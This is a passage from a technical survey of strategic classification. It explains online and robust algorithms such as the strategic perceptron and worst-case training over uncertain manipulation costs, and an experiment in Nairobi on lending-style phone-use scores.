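A linear classifier is a list of weights, so each one is a point in a space of classifiers. Each presented r adds two parallel planes to this space. Classifiers on one side certainly accept the person, those on the other side certainly reject her, and those between the planes could do either. With each round, the planes divide the space into smaller regions. The Grinder algorithm works as follows.

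1. Draw a region at random, favouring regions with low estimated loss but leaving every region some chance in proportion to its volume.
2. Publish a classifier drawn evenly from that region.
3. Observe the presented features and the label, and cut the regions with the two new planes.
4. Update the estimated loss of every region outside the uncertain band, dividing by the probability of obtaining that information, so that rarely observed regions still get a fair estimate.

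If V is the volume of the whole space and v the volume of the smallest region after T rounds, the Stackelberg regret is at most on the order of

√(T · log(T·V/v) · log(V/v))

Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can always do better than about √(T · log(V/v)), so the bound leaves little room for improvement. But v depends on which people arrive. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* points out that some sequences can make v so small that the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees anything.

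The algorithm is also impractical to run with many features. Computing the regions' volumes exactly is believed to be intractable, and even if the volumes could be computed quickly, the running time would grow as Tᵈ for T rounds and d features. A thousand rounds would take on the order of a million steps with two features and 10³⁰ with ten. In simulations with two features and 1,000 rounds, Grinder beat EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns only about the classifier it has just published. Grinder's results worsened as people's radius grew.

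### Why the ordinary perceptron can err forever

A much simpler method works when a linear classifier can separate the true features of qualified and unqualified people with a margin. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and accepts anyone whose score w·x is at least 0. When it wrongly rejects someone, it adds her features to the weights, and when it wrongly accepts someone, it subtracts them. If nobody manipulates, no feature vector is longer than R, and everyone is at least γ from the ideal boundary, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

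*The Strategic Perceptron* shows how three people can cause the classic Perceptron algorithm to fail. Ann, at (−1, 0), and Cat, at (−0.5, −1), are unqualified, and Ben, at (0, −1), is qualified. Each can move by 0.5.

Ann arrives first. The perceptron wrongly accepts her and changes its weights to (1, 0), then correctly accepts Ben. When Cat arrives, she moves to (0, −1), where Ben is, and the perceptron wrongly accepts her. It subtracts those features, which gives weights of (1, 1). Ben is now 0.71 from the boundary, too far for him to move, so the perceptron wrongly rejects him. It adds his features and returns to (1, 0). If Ben and Cat keep taking turns, the perceptron misclassifies every arrival from then on, although weights of (1, 0.5) would classify all three people correctly.

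The corrected version, for straight-line costs and a known radius α, makes two changes. It accepts a person only if w·x/‖w‖ is at least α, so that people whose true score is 0 or more can still get in by moving. It also changes the update for an unqualified person who presents herself exactly on the boundary. She may have moved there from anywhere up to α away, and the learner can't tell how far she came. The algorithm therefore assumes that she moved the full distance, and subtracts

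x − α · w/‖w‖

This may place her farther back than she was, but the error is harmless because the proof shows that w never points away from the ideal weights. Pulling an unqualified person back along w therefore can't move her to the qualified side of the ideal boundary. Qualified people need no correction, because anyone the algorithm wrongly rejects has not moved.

With this version, Ann still causes one mistake and the weights become (1, 0). Ben is now exactly 0.5 from the boundary, and because the paper assumes that people move when indifferent, he moves to (0.5, −1) and gets in. Cat can't reach the boundary. The algorithm makes no further mistakes.

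In general, the algorithm makes at most ((R + α)/γ)² mistakes. If R is 10, α is 2 and γ is 1, the limit is 144, compared with 100 when nobody manipulates. For weighted ℓ1 costs, where each person changes only the most profitable feature, the limit is roughly d + 1 times higher. That version also requires every feature to count in a person's favour, so that the algorithm can reset negative weights to zero and determine in which direction people change their features.

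### Searching for an unknown radius

If the learner doesn't know α, she can run the algorithm with a guess. Two kinds of evidence reveal a bad one.

When the guess is too high, some people appear with scores between 0 and the guessed radius. Anyone there could have reached acceptance if the guess were right, so a single such person is enough to disprove it. The college used the same reasoning when it inferred the radius from the gap in its applicants' scores. When the guess is too low by more than γ/2, the learner may see nothing odd except mistakes. She lowers the guess after the first kind of evidence, and raises it when the mistakes exceed

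4(R + guess + γ/2)² / γ²

When R is 10 and γ is 1, a binary search over the roughly 20 possible values takes about five guesses. But the learner may have to make as many as 625 mistakes before she can conclude that a guess of 2 is too low. The search adds only a logarithmic factor to the theoretical bound, though the constants are large.

Another common complication, a boundary that doesn't pass through the origin, raises the limit on mistakes far more. The standard perceptron handles such a boundary by adding an artificial feature that always equals 1, but this fails here because people can't change that feature. Instead, the algorithm accepts everyone until its first mistake and then rejects everyone until its next, which gives it the genuine features of one unqualified and one qualified person. The ideal boundary crosses the line between these two points, so the algorithm tries points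 along that line as the origin. With the same numbers as before, the limit rises from 144 mistakes to 77,440.

The method also requires people's radii to differ by at most γ/2. For ℓ1 costs, the search for an unknown radius works only if people can change a single known feature.

### Fewer labels and a little noise

The original paper left open what to do when no linear classifier classifies everyone correctly. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) answers this question for a learner who must also pay for each label, such as an employer whose staff review applications by hand.

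They use the fact that people whom the classifier rejects have not manipulated. Their algorithm asks for labels only from rejected people near the boundary, and updates only when one of them turns out to be qualified. It scales her features to a vector x̂ of length 1 and replaces w with

w − 2(w·x̂)x̂

This turns the weights just enough to reverse the sign of her score. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would make the score more negative.) The algorithm requests labels only for people within a band, which narrows by about half at each stage.

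The number of labels and the number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier both grow roughly as d · ln(1/ε), where ε is the target extra error. The number of people the algorithm must examine grows as d/ε. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore roughly doubles the number of labels but requires more than ten times as many people.

The algorithm tolerates little noise. With ten features, a target of 10% and 95% confidence, only about 1.6% of labels may disagree with the best classifier, ignoring the constants in the bound. The learner must know the manipulation cost, and the proof assumes that true features are spread evenly over a ball with the boundary through its centre. This symmetry lets the algorithm ignore the people it accepts, because each has a mirror image among the rejected. The method also suits only institutions that can find out whether a rejected applicant was qualified,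 which a bank seldom can.

### When everyone has a different radius

When everyone shares the same unknown manipulation radius, the learner has only one number to find, but if the radius varies from person to person, the learner may face a new unknown in every round. Shao and colleagues show that the difficulty then depends mostly on what the learner observes and when.

Suppose the learner has a list of n classifiers, one of which judges everyone correctly after they respond to it. Without manipulation, she could follow the majority vote of the remaining classifiers and eliminate at least half of them after each mistake, so with 1,024 classifiers she would make at most 10 mistakes.

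The learner can do equally well against manipulation if she sees each person's true features before publishing a classifier. She ranks the remaining classifiers by how far the person would have to move to be accepted, and publishes the one in the middle. If it rejects a qualified person, the classifiers that require a longer move would have rejected that person too. If it accepts an unqualified person, the classifiers that require a shorter move would also have accepted them. Either mistake lets the learner discard half of the remaining classifiers without knowing the person's radius.

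This fails if the learner must publish first. Suppose each of n rules accepts only one particular certificate, and an opponent chooses the applicants.

- If the college accepts nothing, the opponent sends a qualified applicant who could obtain any certificate. The college rejects her, but every rule on the list would have accepted her, so it learns nothing.
- If the college accepts people without a certificate, the opponent sends an unqualified one who can't obtain any. Every rule on the list would have rejected her, so again it learns nothing.
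- If the college accepts some certificate, the opponent sends an unqualified applicant who already holds it. This mistake eliminates one rule.

The college can therefore make n − 1 mistakes, which is no better than trying the rules one by one. The full results follow, leaving out constants and minor factors.

| What the learner sees | Mistakes in the worst case | People needed for an error of ε |
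|---|---|---|
| true features before publishing, altered ones after | log n | log n / ε |
| true and altered features, both after publishing | n | at most log² n / ε |
| altered features only | n | unknown in general |
| neither | n | n / ε |

The last column applies when people come at random from a fixed population. To reach log² n / ε in the second row, the learner's final rule must come from outside the list and accept anyone whom either of two candidates would accept. If she has to choose from the list, she needs about n / ε people. In the third row, methods that learn only from their mistakes also need about n / ε.

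For realistic classes, n is far larger than log n. A classifier with 100 yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so log n is 100 while n has 31 digits. All the better results assume that each person can reach everything within some distance. If each person's possible moves can be any set, the learner can no longer rank the classifiers by distance and needs about n / ε people, even in the first row.

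### Learning the moves before the labels arrive

These methods need a label soon after each decision. A university waits years to learn whether its admitted students graduate, and by then it has published several more sets of criteria. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, study a learner who gets one labelled, unmanipulated sample at the start and then sees only the altered features of each year's applicants, without labels.

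The unlabelled data are enough to estimate the manipulation graph if the learner knows a family of graphs that contains the true one. Suppose the college publishes a threshold of 5 and knows only that everyone has the same radius. It can rule out a radius of 3 if some new applicants present a score of 2.5, because with that radius they would have moved to 5. It can rule out a radius of 1 because the original sample contains scores between 3 and 4 and the new one doesn't. The general procedure discards every graph under which a rejected applicant could have been accepted by manipulating, then keeps the remaining graphs that predict the most manipulation.

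It doesn't assume exact best responses. People may move to any accepted point within reach, as long as they move when they can.

To choose a classifier, the learner first uses the labelled sample to build about 1/ε candidate graphs, ordered from least to most manipulation. She publishes the best classifier for the middle graph. If people manipulate more than that graph predicts, she discards it and the graphs with less manipulation. Otherwise, she discards the graphs with more. She repeats this with the remaining graphs, which takes about log(1/ε) rounds in total, or seven if ε is 1%. One round is enough when some classifier is perfect and gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

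The search works only if the graphs can be ordered, as when they differ only in radius. If some applicants can retake the exam and others can get help with the essay, neither graph may contain the other, and then halving the list no longer works. Lechner and colleagues also use a loss that counts it as an error when a classifier gives people a reason to manipulate, so their result doesn't guarantee the highest strategic accuracy. A university that admits students once a year would also need seven years to complete seven rounds.

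### Should the learner hide the current rule?

A learner worried about manipulation might prefer to keep each new classifier secret. People would then have to guess from past ones, as university applicants do from last year's cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model them as responding to a weighted average of earlier classifiers, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one after it. (This γ has nothing to do with the perceptron's margin.)

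They find that secrecy can greatly increase the number of mistakes, in some cases by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, and in others by a factor equal to the largest number of feature vectors that can be changed into the same one. The second factor arises because a rejected person who doesn't know the rule may have moved to a point that last year's rule would have accepted, and the learner can't tell where she started. When people know the rule, anyone it rejects has stayed where she was, so the learner sees her true features.

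These are worst-case results for learners that don't randomise, in problems where some classifier is perfect. They don't show that secrecy always hurts. If applicants expect a threshold of 5 and the college applies 5.1 without telling them, its error falls from 20% to 1% for that round. The advantage disappears as applicants learn about the change, and the theorem concerns the whole sequence of rounds.

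### Choosing at random

Randomising is another way to stop an opponent from predicting the classifier. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, the learner knows the manipulation graph. The opponent chooses a person, then the learner draws a classifier at random and shows it to her before she responds. If people instead respond to the probabilities without seeing which classifier was drawn, the regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Concealing the draw helped in the exam where only applicants above 9 were qualified, so whether it is better to reveal the draw depends on the problem.

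Given a list of n classifiers, one of them perfect, the algorithm accepts everyone with probability √(log n / T) in each of T rounds. This lets the learner see the person's genuine features, work out from the graph which candidates would have misjudged that person, and eliminate them. Otherwise, the algorithm publishes a remaining candidate at random, which is probably right if few candidates would err on that person. If many would err, an accept-everyone round eliminates many of them. The expected number of mistakes is on the order of √(T · log n).

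For infinite classes, the bounds use the Littlestone dimension d, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner when nobody manipulates. If each person has at most k possible moves, an opponent can force about d·k mistakes on any deterministic learner. A randomised learner can limit them to about √(T · d · log k) over T rounds. With d at 10 and k at 100, it makes on the order of 200 mistakes in the first 1,000 rounds, where a deterministic learner could make 1,000. The 2026 paper proves that this advantage disappears once T exceeds d·k², or 100,000 rounds in this example, because an opponent can then force about d·k mistakes on any learner.

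When no classifier is perfect, a learner that randomises achieves a Stackelberg regret of about √(T · log n), the same as in ordinary online learning. The previous best bound grew as T^(3/4). To get the better rate in general, the learner must be able to publish classifiers from outside the list.

### What the early rounds cost

The learner gets this information by making worse decisions about real people. With 1,000 candidate classifiers and 10,000 applicants, the randomised algorithm accepts about 260 applicants regardless of their features. A bank would lose money on many of those loans, and some of the borrowers would default. The version of the perceptron that rejects everyone between its first and second mistakes turns away a qualified person so that the learner can see her true features. Dong and colleagues' learner deliberately publishes a slightly wrong classifier to every applicant.

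A regret bound limits the total of these errors but not when they occur or whom they affect. A regret of 300 over 10,000 applicants averages 3%, but it could all come from errors on the first 300 people. Regret also measures only the errors beyond those of the best fixed classifier, so if that classifier misjudges one person in five, a learner with no regret does too.

The average extra error falls quickly only when rounds are short. A spam filter can go through thousands of rounds a day. For a university that sets its criteria once a year, a regret of √T would bring the average below 5 percentage points only after 400 years, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on how good its first few rules are.

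## Choosing one classifier when the cost is uncertain

An institution that can deploy only one classifier can't correct it in later rounds. If it doesn't know exactly what manipulation costs, it needs a classifier that works tolerably well for every cost it considers possible.

In the exam example, suppose the college knows only that applicants can add between 1 and 4 points. A threshold of 7 is perfect if they can add 2, but it misjudges 20% of applicants if they can add 4 and 10% if they can add only 1.

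| Published threshold | Error if radius is 1 | Error if radius is 2 | Error if radius is 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 7.5 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 9 | 30% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

A threshold of 7.5 has the lowest worst-case error, misclassifying at most 15% of applicants. A threshold of 9, which assumes that people will move as far as they can, has the same worst-case error as a threshold of 6. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn against such deliberately pessimistic guesses. Manipulation by qualified people corrects errors that the learner would otherwise make, so if the learner overestimates manipulation, some of the corrections it relies on don't happen.

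### What a small error in the cost can do

When the cost is known and norm-based, gaming need not reduce accuracy, because the learner can take the best linear classifier for unmanipulated data and raise its threshold to cancel the manipulation. If k is the most that anyone can profitably raise her score, the rule w·x + b ≥ 0 becomes w·x + b − k ≥ 0.

The learner needs only the number k for this, but it needs k accurately. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost matrices, however similar, and any share ε up to one half, there is a population with these properties:

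- a share ε of the people are qualified;
- for each of the two costs, some linear classifier makes no errors;
- a classifier that is perfect for the cost with the longer reach misjudges a share ε under the other cost;
- a classifier that is perfect for the cost with the shorter reach misjudges a share 1 − ε under the other cost.

The theorem as printed gives the last of these errors for the cost under which the classifier is perfect, which is impossible. The proof shows that the error occurs under the other cost.

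Suppose half of a college's applicants have a true exam score of 4.99 and the other half 5.01. If the radius is 2, meaning applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 points, a threshold of 7 separates the two groups perfectly. But if the radius is really 2.1, everyone gets in, and if it is 1.9, nobody does, so the college is wrong about half the applicants in either case.

The same population shows a limit of worst-case design. If the college knows only that the radius is either 2 or 2.1, any threshold it publishes will misclassify half the applicants for at least one of those values. It can reduce the expected error to 25% in either case by tossing a coin to choose between thresholds of 7 and 7.1 and announcing the result. The population is artificial, because it was constructed for the proof after the two costs were fixed, with every applicant close to the boundary. When scores are spread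 evenly, an error of 0.1 in the radius adds only 1 percentage point to the error rate.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also study a less hostile population, with equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people in two round, bell-shaped clusters. Let m be the distance from each cluster's centre to the ideal boundary, s the standard deviation, and e the distance by which the wrong cost misplaces the boundary. The added error is

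Φ(m/s) − ½ · [Φ((m − e)/s) + Φ((m + e)/s)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If m is 2 and s is 1, the right cost gives an error of 2.3%. Misplacing the boundary by 1 raises the error to 8%, by 2 to 25% and by 3 to 42%.

Small errors in the cost matrix matter most for features that are easy to change, because e depends on the matrix's inverse. If people will accept a total cost of 1 and a feature's entry in the matrix is 0.04, they can change that feature by 1/√0.04 = 5 units. A learner that estimates the entry as 0.01 predicts a change of 10 units. The same error of 0.03 on an entry of 4 alters the predicted change by less than half a percent.

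Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot cases in which a tiny proportional error in the whole cost matrix makes the added classification error approach 50% as the number of features grows. This requires people to be able to change their features by a very large amount. If every entry is off by 1%, the boundary is off by about 0.5% of the manipulation radius, so the radius would have to be 200 times the distance m for the boundary to reach the centre of a cluster. When people can manipulate their features only slightly, a rough estimate of the cost does limited harm, unless many people are near the boundary.

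### A hinge loss for any norm-based cost

To train against a whole set of costs, the learner needs a loss that shows how each cost affects the result. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extend the strategic hinge loss, which Levanon and Rosenfeld introduced in their 2022 paper, from straight-line distance to any norm-based cost. Let ‖v‖ be the length of a move v as the cost function measures it, and r the greatest length for which acceptance is worth the price. The most that a person can add to her score is

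the maximum of w·v over all moves v with ‖v‖ ≤ r, which equals r‖w‖*

‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest rise in score that a move of length 1 can produce. It appears because people move in the direction that raises their score most per unit of cost. For the Mahalanobis cost it is √(wᵀM⁻¹w), which also divides the shortfall in the formula for the lowest-cost route to acceptance. For a weighted ℓ1 cost it is the highest ratio of a feature's weight in w to the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

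Suppose the college adds an exam mark and an essay mark, an exam point takes 1 unit of effort and an essay point takes 2, and applicants will spend up to 2 units in total. If total effort is the square root of the sum of the squared efforts on each part, the dual norm is √(1 + ¼) ≈ 1.12, and an applicant can gain up to 2.24 points by working on both. If total effort is the sum of the two efforts, the dual norm is 1, and an applicant can gain up to 2 points by working only on the exam.

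Putting the largest possible rise into the hinge loss gives

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + r‖w‖*)}

This loss is never smaller than the classification error after people respond. The cost affects it only through r‖w‖*, which is a single number for a given classifier, however many entries the cost matrix has. The bound on how well the loss generalises to new people holds for every cost in the set at once. Its size depends on the largest dual norm the set allows, but not on how many costs the set contains.

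As with straight-line distance, the loss needs a penalty to be convex. Here the penalty is λr‖w‖*, with λ at least the share of qualified people. The ordinary penalty on the length of w is a poor substitute. If half the people are qualified and the smallest eigenvalue of M is 0.01, λ would have to be at least 5 instead of ½. With a set of possible costs, the lowest-cost direction under any of them would determine how heavy the penalty had to be.

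### Minimising the worst case

The learner describes its uncertainty by an interval for each feature's entry in the cost matrix, and solves

choose w and b to minimise the maximum, over all costs in the set, of (average strategic hinge loss + λr‖w‖*)

Each cost has its own penalty inside the maximum because the dual norm depends on the cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose the following loop for a learner that can process all its records at once.

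1. For the current w, find the smallest and largest values that ‖w‖* can take within the set.
2. Find the value in this range with the highest total loss. As ‖w‖* grows, the loss falls for qualified people and rises for unqualified ones, and each person's loss changes slope at one point. The algorithm sorts these points and checks them in order.
3. Adjust w and b to reduce the loss under that worst cost.
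4. Repeat, and keep the best classifier found.

The search in step 2 only needs to compare two costs, one with every feature as easy to change as the set allows and one with every feature as hard to change as the set allows. This is because each person's loss is a convex function of ‖w‖*, so the sum of the losses is also convex, and a convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at one of the endpoints.

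A learner with too many records to process at once must work on small random batches, and a batch can't reliably identify the worst cost. The second algorithm therefore keeps a weighted list of candidate costs, ranging from high to low, with the costs of all features changing together. After every batch, it increases the weights of the costs with high losses and adjusts the classifier to reduce the weighted average loss. It returns the average of all the classifiers it has tried. Using a single list avoids a grid over every combination of feature costs, which would grow exponentially with the number of features. By the same convexity argument, the two ends of the list would be enough.

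After T rounds, the first algorithm's worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The second algorithm has the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

These guarantees concern the penalised hinge loss, and its minimum can be far from the classifier with the lowest worst-case error. In the exam example with radii from 1 to 4, the smallest worst-case hinge loss without the penalty is 0.30, at a threshold of 7.5. This threshold also has the lowest worst-case error, 15%, although a loss of 0.30 guarantees only that the error is at most 30%. With λ at ½, the smallest value that ensures convexity, the best threshold becomes 9 and the loss 0.89. The penalty is four times as large for a radius of 4 as for a radius of 1, so the lowest cost determines the maximum and is the only one that affects the choice of threshold.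 A pessimistic guess would have given the same overcautious threshold, which has a worst-case error of 30%.

A learner can correct much of this after training by keeping the weights w, trying different thresholds, and counting the errors on its records for each possible value of ‖w‖*. This is a search over two numbers, and in the exam example it gives 7.5 again.

### One experiment with a wrong cost

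Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call their focus "entirely theoretical". The evidence from training comes from a small experiment by Levanon and Rosenfeld in 2021, which used the same worst-case objective but smoothed responses instead of the dual norm.

The experiment used two clusters of points in two dimensions, centred 0.6 to either side of zero. The cost of moving was v times the squared distance. The true v was 0.5, so people could move up to 2 units for a gain of 2, but the learner's estimate was v = 2, which implies a limit of only 1 unit. Training on this estimate gave 74% accuracy, compared with about 100% for training on the true v. Training to handle every v from 0.3 to 3.7 gave 91%.

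The 91% figure is the accuracy at the true cost, which lies inside the set, rather than the worst-case accuracy. The set covers radii from about 0.7 to 2.6. A boundary placed to suit both ends is about 0.3 units from its ideal position when the radius is 2, which fits the reported accuracy well. At either end of the set, it would be off by 0.9 units, and the classifier would classify only a little over half the people correctly. The experiment shows that a robust learner can recover most of the loss from a bad estimate when the true cost is moderately far from the estimate, but with a set this wide, the guaranteed accuracy is hardly better than guessing.

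### When today's rule changes tomorrow's costs

So far the cost has been unknown but fixed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) considers costs that depend on the institution's earlier decisions. For example, when American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The criteria in one year thus affected the cost of manipulating each part of an application the next year.

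In their model a college chooses a rule twice. In the first year it knows the costs. Its choice of weights w determines a set Ω(w) of costs that may arise in the second year. The actual costs then become known, and the college chooses a new rule w' to suit them. In the first year it solves

minimise over w: loss of w now + the maximum over costs in Ω(w) of (the minimum over w' of the loss of w' next year)

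A vector ω, with one entry per feature, describes how easy each feature is to manipulate. Doubling an entry halves the cost of changing that feature. The set of possible ω contains every non-negative ω that satisfies Fω ≤ h + Gw. Here h sets the baseline limits, G describes how each of the rule's weights w loosens or tightens them, and F describes how easier manipulation of one feature restricts the others. In the main experiment, putting more weight on the test made test scores easier to manipulate the next year, on the assumption that students would shift resources towards test preparation.

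The nested problem is hard to solve exactly. Alhanouti and colleagues replace the dual norm with a simpler upper bound, replace products of unknowns with linear inequalities, and build a list of bad scenarios, finding a new one each time they improve the rule. Their method took about 12 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 hours for an exhaustive search, but its total loss averaged 24.5% above the optimum. Keeping the exact formula for the first year cut the gap to 10.75% and took 3 seconds longer.

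The upper bound on the dual norm also makes the college overestimate manipulation. With straight-line costs, four features and all the weight on one of them, the bound is twice the true value, so the college would treat a radius of 2 as 4. Alhanouti and colleagues consider this an advantage when accepting unqualified people is a more serious mistake than rejecting qualified ones. When the two mistakes are equally serious, overestimating has the same drawback as any pessimistic guess.

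The experiment tested the method on simulated applicants, with test scores and numbers of activities drawn from American data for 2018 and 2019. A formula determined who was qualified. The baseline was a college that ignored how its first rule affected later costs. The figures are per 100 applicants.

| | First year, aware | First year, unaware | Second year, aware | Second year, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
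| Errors | 26.80 | 25.92 | 7.43 | 23.74 |
| Manipulations by qualified people | 23.52 | 9.12 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| Manipulations by unqualified people | 13.44 | 24.64 | 2.30 | 16.46 |

Over the two years, the errors add up to 34.23 for the aware college and 49.66 for the other. The aware college's first rule raised the cost of manipulation in the second year, and few people then attempted it. But under that rule, more than twice as many qualified applicants had to manipulate in the first year. The aware college's loss of accuracy in the first year was within the margin of error here, but with ten features it was large, at 38.3 errors against 26.4.

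The costs may not explain the gain in accuracy. Both colleges know the second year's costs before they choose the second rule. By the argument for known costs, a college that could set its threshold freely and find the best linear rule would make the same number of errors whatever those costs were. The applicants come from the same population in both years, so a rule with an error of about 7% must have been available in the first year too, with a higher threshold, but neither college found it. This could be because the rule in the model has no separate threshold, or because the penalty in the baseline's training grows as the cost of manipulation falls. Better training for a known cost might have improved accuracy as much as planning ahead did.

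Keeping manipulation costly still reduces the burden on qualified applicants, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. If exam points became half as costly, the college could raise its threshold from 7 to 9 and still make no errors, but the average burden on qualified applicants would double from 0.4 to 0.8.

The model also has a flaw in how it treats the scale of the weights. Halving all the weights in a rule of the form w·x ≥ 0 changes nobody's verdict, so it can't affect what applicants do or what tutors charge. But it changes the limits h + Gw, and with the positive entries of G in the main experiment, it makes next year's manipulation look more expensive. The aware college's smaller set of costs could therefore partly reflect smaller weights. A college that used the method should hold the sum of the weights constant, which the model's constraints allow.

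### Too cautious, and for which set?

Designing for the worst case sacrifices performance in other cases. If the radius turns out to be 2, a threshold of 7.5 misclassifies 5% of applicants and imposes a burden of 0.625 on the qualified, while a threshold of 7 makes no errors and imposes a burden of 0.4. Suppose a college assigns a probability of 80% to a radius of 2 and 10% each to radii of 1 and 4. Its expected error is then 3% with a threshold of 7 and 7% with 7.5. If it trusts those probabilities and cares about the average error, it should choose 7.

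The college may not have such probabilities. Hikri and Rosenfeld distinguish statistical uncertainty, which requires a prior, from worst-case ambiguity, which doesn't. A college with a thousand similar decisions to make can reasonably choose by average error. For a single rule that will stay in force for years, a guess at the probabilities may be no better founded than a guess at the cost, and the college may reasonably accept an average error 4 points higher to protect against the 20% error.

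With linear classifiers and norm-based costs, the lowest error achievable when the cost is known is the same for every cost. A learner that minimises its worst-case error therefore also minimises its worst-case regret, which is the most error it could have avoided by knowing the cost. This weakens, in this setting, a common objection to worst-case methods, that they can sacrifice accuracy in other scenarios for a tiny improvement in one where no classifier does well.

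The guarantee's dependence on the chosen set of costs is a more serious problem. In the exam, each additional point of uncertainty about the radius adds 5 percentage points to the guaranteed error. A college that allowed for any radius from 0 to 10 could guarantee an error no lower than 50%, which it could also achieve by rejecting everybody. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee may not apply. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance declines gradually as the true cost moves outside the set, provided the problem is smooth enough, but do not prove it. In the exam, performance falls by 10 percentage points for each point of radius outside the set if applicants are spread evenly, but collapses at once if they are packed at 4.99 and 5.01.

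Even experts can easily make mistakes when they set manipulation costs by hand. Alhanouti and colleagues wanted activities to be twice as costly to manipulate as test scores, in line with figures of $2,000 to $6,000 for several years of one activity and $100 to $1,400 for test preparation. In the cost matrix, they entered 6 for activities and 3 for test scores. But their cost function takes a square root, so activities are only 1.41 times as costly.

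Data can narrow the set. Lechner and colleagues, for example, use unlabelled applications from earlier rounds. Suppose another college had published a threshold of 5 on the same exam, and 300 applicants had responded. If the highest score below 5 was 2.95, the shared radius must be below 2.05, because that applicant would otherwise have moved. The radius is also very probably above 1.95, because if it were smaller, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one score between 2.95 and 3.05. A set from 1.95 to 2.05 gives a worst-case error of only 0.5%. The estimate is much less precise if radii differ from person to person.

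For costs that respond to the rule, Alhanouti and colleagues suggest estimating G from past policy changes and the manipulation that followed them, and F from how families have traded one kind of preparation for another. They also suggest asking admissions officers. Few institutions have changed their criteria often enough to allow an estimate of a whole matrix, and even the sign of an effect can be unclear. When colleges dropped test requirements, the price of test preparation fell, which would make scores easier to manipulate when they count for less. The main experiment assumes that more weight on a feature makes it easier to manipulate. In a variant that assumed the reverse, the aware college again did better, with 40.44 errors over two years against 67.11. But in both cases the college planned with a set that had the right sign, and the experiment drew the second year's costs from that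 same set.

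## Whether people behave as the models assume

Every method so far relies on a description of how people respond, and almost every experiment simulated those responses with a formula. If the description is wrong, a robust classifier can do worse than an ordinary one. In the exam example, if nobody manipulated, the strategy-blind threshold of 5 would make no errors, while the threshold of 7 would misjudge a fifth of applicants.

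### A test on phone users in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) deployed a strategy-robust rule on real people in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, and they know of no earlier study that did so. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used the phone. The app imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which score borrowers by their phone use. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the user had a high income.

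The payment was a linear score, α + β·x, and the researchers assumed quadratic costs. A person whose natural behaviour is x then moves to x + C⁻¹β, where C is that person's cost matrix. As in the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, everyone shifts a little and nobody stops at a threshold. The researchers estimated both the costs and the rule.

1. In control weeks the app paid everyone the same, which showed how people behave without incentives.
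2. In other weeks it gave each person a randomly chosen reward or penalty for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The size of the response shows how costly that behaviour is to change.
3. They fitted one cost per behaviour and let people differ in how easily they manipulate, partly according to how skilled with technology they said they were.
4. They chose α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))², where y is the payment that the person's true characteristics call for.

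In the fitted model, a reward of one US cent per text message adds about 29 texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call adds about two calls. Incoming calls and texts are harder to change than outgoing ones, and the average length of a call hardly changes. The individual estimates are rough. The direct estimate for texts sent was 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1, although the responses taken together were clearly not due to chance.

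The standard income rule paid for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts. The robust rule dropped incoming texts, cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three quarters, and kept most of the weight on calls. The table gives the typical payment error in dollars (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics the app predicted.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
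|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no manipulation | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule disclosed, as the cost model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Rule kept secret, actual | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, actual | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the robust rule had an 11% lower error than the standard one. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while the disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret. For the income challenge alone, the difference was $0.19, about the size of the standard errors, so the evidence for the robust rule depends on the pooled figures.

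The theory does less well in the second row, where the cost model predicted that the robust rule would reduce the error by $3.76 and the actual reduction was $0.51. The model was nearly right about the robust rule's error but greatly overestimated the standard rule's. A rule that puts little weight on easily changed behaviour is probably less sensitive to mistakes about how much people change it, which would explain why the method helped despite its poor predictions.

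Björkegren and colleagues also checked some of their assumptions. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, but people responded less to penalties than to rewards. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as the person at the 10th. This spread matters more than the average, because a rule with a constant term can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. The spread was also the least firmly estimated part of the model. The researchers scaled it by rule of thumb, at first making it large enough for the two rules to differ meaningfully.

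The experiment supports estimating costs from randomised incentives when payments rise smoothly with the score. It doesn't test accept-or-reject decisions, where people have a reason to stop exactly at the boundary. The phone data also explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so there was little predictive accuracy to lose.

### Estimating costs without an experiment

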